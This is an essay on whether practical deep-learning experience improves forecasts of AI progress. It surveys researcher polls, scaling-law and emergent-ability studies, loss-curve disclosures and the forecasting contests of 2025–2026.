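In June 2022, Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who does not train models, turned this sort of disagreement into a bet. He had noticed that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often mixed up the parts of a scene. When prompted for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, it might put the key somewhere else. Marcus and others saw such failures as a sign that these systems did not understand how words combine. Alexander thought larger models would fix them, because GPT-3 had fixed many of the errors Marcus had found in GPT-2.

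A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world. He and Alexander bet $100 on five prompts, including the raven, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best image generator of June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if it produced at least one fully correct picture for three of the five.

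Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that some details were wrong and that robots had replaced the people in the prompts. OpenAI's newer image generator had met the terms by the deadline, and Alexander announced in July 2025 that he had won.

Alexander made this forecast by looking at what had happened to the previous list of failures and expecting the same again, which required no feel for neural networks. The terms also favoured him, since a system could pass with only one good picture in ten. The bet therefore tested whether the ability would appear but did not test its reliability, which was Marcus's larger concern.

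### What most researchers believed

Marcus's doubts about scaling were common among people who worked on language, though he wrote as a dissenter. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, in May and June of that year. They received responses from 480 people and analysed the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. These were about 5% of the researchers who met that standard, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

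The respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but the average guess was 47%.

About half of respondents agreed that progress would require explicit linguistic structure, such as grammar, a view fairly close to Marcus's. Respondents had underestimated how many of their colleagues thought so. But 57% considered recent work on large models a significant step towards AGI. The statement about scaling was also extreme, and somebody could reject it while still expecting enormous progress from larger models, so the 17% who agreed with it doesn't mean that the other 83% expected a wall.

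The 30-point error could mislead anyone who wants to defer to practitioners. An observer who asked a few researchers in 2022 what the field thought would have heard that it was evenly split on scaling, when believers were a small minority. Researchers at a handful of companies were producing the most visible results, and their colleagues may have mistaken their confidence for the general view. The survey also gives some support to Steinhardt, who had said that his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. He at least avoided the common mistake of overestimating the field's enthusiasm for scaling.

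Most of these researchers worked in universities, where few people could afford to train the largest models. The survey is therefore good evidence about people with hands-on experience of language processing in general, but much weaker evidence about people who had trained networks of many sizes.

### Dates from thousands of researchers

The AI Impacts project asked researchers for dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2016 about a fifth of them replied. The surveys asked about two distant events in different words. In one version, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each event a 50% chance:

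| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers' answers differed by 69 to 104 years depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. The date they gave for tasks also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the public could see as easily as researchers could. If experience had given researchers a firm sense of where the technology was heading, their forecasts should have depended less on the wording and on the latest product.

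Shorter-range questions are a better test. In 2016, the researchers also forecast 32 narrower milestones. Some abilities with language came early:

- They expected AI to write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, in about 2024 (rather than 2026, the date Cotra and Piper gave), and it did so in 2021.
- They expected it to write a high-school history essay good enough for a high grade in about 2026. ChatGPT could produce passable ones in late 2022.

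The researchers expected some milestones too early. They thought AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, and that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. Neither had happened by early 2023.

At that point Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He judged that the researchers had expected nine of the milestones by then and that ten had happened. Their median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21. Making every forecast 1.5 times slower would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them 1.5 times faster, to 0.29. So the researchers were not too cautious overall in 2016. But answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so they were only slightly better than that at telling which milestones would come first.

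Progress then far outpaced some later forecasts. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around the middle of the century. Three years later, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cited a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which also settles the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

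Grace and colleagues also found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when researchers in 2016 expected machines to do every task. Geography did predict it. Researchers from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. But since the forecasts depended more on where researchers grew up than on how long they had worked in the field, they probably didn't come mainly from experience.

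### The plateau of 2024

Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall resurfaced in November 2024, this time with reports from inside the labs. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, had believed in scale since at least 2014. Altman replied online that "there is no wall". Marcus wrote that the reports confirmed what he had said in 2022.

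OpenAI had already shown another way to make progress in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Developers make these models by using reinforcement learning to reward a pretrained model for reaching correct answers, usually after it writes out a long chain of reasoning. After reasoning models appeared, the best score on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else also contributed.

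Figures that came out two years later suggest that Sutskever and Altman were talking about different things. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the physicist who had led the 2020 scaling-law paper, by then chief science officer at Anthropic, compared models' pretraining loss with their capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index:

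| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

The first three had almost identical loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had lower loss than any of them and still scored below o1 and o3. Someone who judged progress by loss in 2024 would have seen a plateau, even though what the best models could do was improving faster.

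The 2024 argument is a poor test of intuition because both sides could claim to have been right. Practitioners inside the labs knew before the public that the next model had disappointed, but they knew it from inside information rather than intuition.

Even practitioners may generalise too readily from their own lab. In late 2026, nostalgebraist, the early critic of GPT-3, split the capability trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later. A researcher who judged only by Anthropic's models in early 2025 could easily have missed the change.

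### Pretraining speeds up again

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, which companies almost never disclose. The loss measures how well each model predicts the company's own code before any later training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. For a more recent model, which began producing major results in mathematics, the figure is about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (The figures aren't comparable with GPT-3's loss of about 1.7 on ordinary text, because code is easier to predict.)

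Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later one.

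The reports of a plateau were right about OpenAI, where loss stayed nearly flat until 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

The figures don't show what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. But gw (2026), a forum user, argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the flat stretch reflected one company's difficulties more than any limit of deep learning, and the steep part may not last.

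Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The newer system tends to use fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. The average loss per token can therefore rise even if the model has improved, which would make progress during the flat stretch look smaller than it was. This would not explain the steep fall among the later models if they all divide text the same way.

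Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this pattern. Neither Altman's 2024 denial of a wall nor Marcus's claim of diminishing returns contained a number or date. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he didn't know what they would be.

### What remains of the reliability complaint

Marcus's most durable criticism was that deep-learning systems make stupid mistakes that no person would make. He described one system that labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was stuck to the apple, and another that mistook an overturned bus for a snowplough. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured errors of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them.

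They arranged the questions in families of four close variants to measure consistency as well as accuracy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and weaker models did far worse.

Compounding errors explain much of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Marcus could fairly reply that compounding errors are the problem with using such a system to drive a car or read scans, where it has to be right thousands of times in a row.

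The questions also make models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy problems that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. The launch announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), reports significant progress on the exam in the previous six months.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than it did with text. Marcus's apple and bus examples would still be typical of such errors. In 2022 he also mocked GPT-3 for a language mistake. It had continued a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice with the claim that drinking it is fatal. Marcus attributed both kinds of mistake to one underlying defect, but developers have made much more progress on the language mistakes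 than on the visual ones.

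## Whether emergent abilities could be predicted

OpenAI's loss figures don't show what its models can do. Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's essay that it was "not at all clear a priori" that skills such as productive reasoning and advanced mathematics would appear at the losses where they did. Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's reply that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it.

By then, researchers had spent several years trying to predict abilities with formulas. Whether they succeeded matters to the argument about experience, because anyone with the data can use a formula that works. If no formula works, intuition could help more, but somebody still has to show that it does.

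### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

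"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) includes results on a set of arithmetic problems, among them three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to solve these at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models didn't until 68 billion, with roughly five times as much training compute. So somebody who had seen the jump in one family of models could still have badly misjudged when it would come in another.

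Brown and colleagues, who had trained GPT-3, suspected that it did no better than chance on WiC, a word-meaning test, because it reads text only from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. DeepMind's Chinchilla failed the test too, but Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. A two-way design might have worked as well, but it wasn't necessary. In the argument over nostalgebraist's critique, dxu had suggested that a flat curve might only mean the model was still too small, which turned out to be the better guess for WiC.

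Wei and colleagues also found that some techniques help only large models. Prompting LaMDA to write out its reasoning was no better than ordinary prompting until the model had tens of billions of parameters.

### A concession from inside a lab

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had already written in February 2022, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, that developers could predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. The team included Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. If any practitioners could sense in advance what a larger model would do, we should expect these researchers to.

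"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of sudden jumps. The first is GPT-3's arithmetic. The second is DeepMind's Gopher, which scored under 30% on MMLU in every version below 6 billion parameters, but 60% at 280 billion. The third is a series of Google models that write programs. The share of their programs that worked rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

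Ganguli and colleagues explained that these jumps can occur while loss falls smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. They used the weather comparison that Amodei later repeated in his interview with Patel, so his modest account of what he could foresee predates the interview.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" points out that an ability may stay unknown until a user happens to try it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic. A forecaster has to think of an ability before estimating when it will appear, and extending a curve doesn't help with that.

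The concession is credible because it came from people with an excellent record of predicting loss. But it also partly served Anthropic's interests, since Anthropic was recommending policies to make large models safer, and the case for those policies is stronger if the models are unpredictable.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. The model improves gradually, but an all-or-nothing score hides the improvement until it is nearly complete.

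Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and that one wrong step spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a problem takes ten correct steps to solve, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 70% barely changes the final score, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score from about 11% to 60%. Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 such problems, a model that gets 60% of steps right will score zero more than half the time.

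Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

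They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One requires the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. (This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two scores to begin with.)

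The argument explains part of GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition. If we treat each answer as three digits with independent errors, accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%, which is a less dramatic but still large improvement. The calculation is rough because errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged. For example, one failure to carry can make several digits wrong.

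Jumps on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way, because the model gives a single answer. Wei and colleagues had already made this objection in 2022. Researchers later found that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the jump remained even when they scored models by the probability assigned to the right answer.

Schaeffer returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which attributes the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong options. A model that assigns 30% to the right option on a multiple-choice question will pick it if the three wrong ones get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one.

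Even where the scoring explains a jump, a forecaster has to know the underlying curve beforehand to predict it. In the example above, somebody who expected 90% accuracy per step when the true figure was 95% would have forecast a score of 35% instead of 60%. People also usually care about whether the whole answer is right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues identified a better quantity to extrapolate only after the jumps had happened.

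### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had meanwhile used a smoother score to forecast an ability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. OpenAI then tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, from models that had used at most a thousandth as much compute, and registered this forecast internally before training finished.

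The programs came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 exercises. OpenAI's researchers left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. They estimated how often each model solved each exercise, took the logarithm of that pass rate, and averaged over the group. The result followed a power law:

−average log(pass rate) ≈ α × C^(−k)

Here C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. As an invented example, suppose the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A small model for which the left-hand side is 4 has a typical pass rate of about 2%. After three tenfold increases, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the typical pass rate is about 61%. A forecaster who knew only that small models nearly always fail would have had no reason to expect that rise.

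OpenAI plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecast was almost as accurate for most of the other groups. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is some of the best evidence that anyone can forecast an ability across a large increase in scale. But the method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so it could not have predicted an ability they completely lacked. The public also didn't see the forecast until the result was released.

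In Hindsight Neglect, one of the tasks in the report, the model reads about somebody who took a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision, given the odds. The questions that test this are those in which a bad bet pays off or a good one loses, so the model has to ignore the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

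OpenAI's researchers made the HumanEval forecast by fitting a formula to results from smaller models they had trained in the same way as GPT-4. An outsider could have fitted the same formula, but no outsider had the data. Hands-on experience probably helped the researchers develop training methods that behave predictably across model sizes, which the GPT-4 report describes as a large part of the project. Without those methods, the results from smaller models would not have formed a reliable curve to extend.

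### Predicting the jump from public models

Researchers at Berkeley took on the harder case, in which every available model scores at about chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They therefore fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve to the loss at which the ability appeared:

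threshold loss = k × (log D)^a + c

The constants k, a and c come from the fit. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a public series of models. They used versions with 3 billion parameters to predict when the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion would start to succeed. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the correct loss. That margin is quite wide, since in another example they estimated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take a model more than four times as large.

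The method also couldn't predict far ahead. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it worked with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge, but on the other two benchmarks it needed about half. By comparison, GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model trained alongside it. Snell and colleagues said their results fell "far short" of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast range, though OpenAI had the easier problem.

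The researchers already knew when the larger OpenLLaMA models would succeed. They made one prediction without knowing the answer, that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at around 325 billion parameters. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model had only 70 billion parameters.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks instead of training their own models. They found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first number, which is close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that related these numbers to a model's score on a harder task.

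Ruan and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to weaker models could predict the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted those scores well, and much better than curves based on training compute. With many more models on the graph, what had looked like sudden jumps turned out to be steep but smooth increases. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

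Someone with no hands-on experience of deep learning could have done much of this work in a spreadsheet. In another test, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as 47. But the method predicts one of a model's scores from its others, so it only works for models that already exist. To forecast next year's models, somebody would first have to predict their general capability. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rises steadily with compute within a family of models, but that families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

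### How often the curves fail

We can't judge how often this kind of forecasting works from successful examples alone. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a simple relationship between loss and scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

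Scores on the same task could also scale differently for different research groups. Two groups trained models on the same collection of web text and tested them on CommonsenseQA. One group's scores followed a clean curve as loss fell, while the other's went up and down. The groups used different network designs and numbers of answer choices, among other things.

The 39% counts only tasks that fit one simple kind of curve. Some of the sudden jumps might fit an S-shape, although an S-shape is hard to extend when all the data come from its flat part. A practitioner's judgement might still help in deciding when to trust a curve, but Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the data and running standard statistical checks, which a statistician who had never trained a network could also do.

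### The best methods of 2026

The most accurate forecasts of this kind so far come from another Stanford group, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026). In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, they gave hints to small models that would otherwise score zero. For example, they might show a model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with most of its words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the weaker model writes.

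With enough help, even weak models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger. More help has much the same effect as more compute. van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to both:

score ≈ S(b₁ × log compute + b₂ × hint + b₃)

The full formula also sets a minimum and a maximum score. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they put in its compute and set the hint to zero.

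Models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute were enough to predict its GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with a tenth of the target's compute still left it 12 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score close to 100%, but the model scored 12%.

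These were forecasts of models that already existed. The most accurate version of the method needs a stronger teacher model, which a lab at the frontier might not have. It also relied on averaging several training runs at most model sizes. With only the original run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method needs a benchmark with written solutions, which gets harder to build as models improve.

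The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), published the same month, is much more pessimistic. It argues that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. This claim now seems too strong for school mathematics, but it is more reasonable for dangerous abilities, the review's main concern, because there may be no test with worked solutions for an ability that nobody has anticipated.

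van Adrichem and colleagues released their code and data, so outsiders can apply the method without any feel for neural networks. Inventing it probably did take knowledge of how models behave, as did Snell's idea of using fine-tuning. But none of these studies asked practitioners to guess the same scores, so we don't know whether an experienced person could have beaten an error of 4.3 points.

Chance limits how well anyone can predict emergent abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights strongly affect when it gains an ability. Larger models gain abilities earlier and more often, but a forecaster who knows only a model's size and data can at best give a probability.

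Looking inside a model during training may help predict emergent abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. He based the predictions on a simpler component that forms first and attends to the previous token. This sign put the models in almost exactly the right order, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. In a different artificial language, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability, so he had to add a second condition. Nobody has shown that the method works for large models, and only people with access to a model during training could try it.

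A more basic difficulty for outsiders is that the public record is poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that few systems had published figures for both computing power and capability, that benchmarks changed between versions, and that much of the evidence came from a few sources. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining complicates forecasts further. A lab's researchers know what later training they plan, so they can allow for it even if they use the same formula as everyone else.

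## Forecasts made since 2025, up to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Since late 2024, hundreds of people, many of whom work in AI, have made dated numerical forecasts about models that nobody had trained yet.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, while people were arguing about whether progress from scaling had stalled. (Lifland is the forecaster who, in 2021, badly underestimated future progress on the MATH benchmark.) The 421 respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, AI companies' revenue and a few other things.

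Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reported that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. AI Digest had recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 put that date at 2047. The respondents were therefore fairly junior and had unusually high expectations of AI, so we shouldn't treat them as typical practitioners.

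| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

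(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score of a strong reference solution.)

These medians were much more accurate than Hypermind's 2021 forecast for MATH. The largest error was on Cybench, partly because AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20. Some respondents also thought that labs would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

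The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because early respondents tended to guess too low and later ones too high. The benchmark consists of several hundred original problems, most of which would take an expert mathematician hours or days. In late December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

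The people who answered after the announcement had also started from a high figure, OpenAI's own measurement of 24%. Epoch AI's tests of o3 never gave more than about 19%.

Knowing the benchmark well didn't prevent this mistake. The researcher who wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, had predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. Even 75% had seemed reasonable to the researcher, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of those. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether models could solve it. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, made the opposite error in 2021 and expected too little progress.

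### Did the experienced respondents do better?

The published results don't show whether people with hands-on deep learning experience made more accurate forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues charted the forecasts by respondents' experience, but Epoch AI's comparison of accuracy divides people by when they expected machines to outperform humans at everything. Those who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Expecting rapid progress therefore gave no visible advantage in forecasting over one year, at least among people who mostly expected progress to be fast.

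Practice at forecasting seems to have mattered, judging by the names near the top of the leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years researching AI forecasts, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the organization's staff at 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. None of these five is known mainly for training networks. However, the three staff members are those who agreed to share their names, and the leaderboard covers only a handful of related questions from a single year, so luck could have affected the rankings considerably.

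Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath, and 70% for Cybench, all fairly close to the intended 80%. Only 58% contained the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

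Respondents had mixed success with abilities that no single benchmark measures. OpenAI rated its models by how much they could help with dangerous activities. The median respondent thought the cybersecurity rating would probably rise, and it did. But the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would decide a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create a biological, chemical or similar threat. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 met this standard by the end of the year. Many respondents had focused on whether models could invent a new kind of threat, and thought too little about how much models might help a beginner with a known one.

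AI Digest ran another survey in January 2026, but most of it can't be scored until the year ends. Cotra published separate forecasts that month, and at least one of them, about METR's time horizon, needed revising within weeks. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would take to do it, so a model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours.

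The record was then just under five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder. Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By then she worked at METR, so she knew the measurements as well as almost anyone. She also warned that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

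Planned Obsolescence records that in January she was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics Olympiad, which it did. She was equally confident that AI would not write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That second forecast looks wrong after what happened in the autumn.

### A panel that separates the groups

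The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed for comparing people with different experience. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, began it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people regularly for three years. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They all answer the same questions during the same few weeks, and many explain their reasoning.

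In the first three surveys, the organisers found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. They compared every pair of groups on each question about the pace of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. They did not find that economists were sceptics or that people in the industry were unusually optimistic.

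If computer scientists and economists give the same median forecast, neither median can be more accurate, however the questions resolve. Technical knowledge might still help individuals, but it evidently doesn't shift the group's median.

The panel is a weaker test of experience with large models, though. Only 20 of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and not everyone at those companies trains networks. If a dozen people had a good sense of what larger models would do, the median of the 76 industry forecasts could easily fail to show it.

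Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts. For example, 23% of experts thought AI would essentially master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

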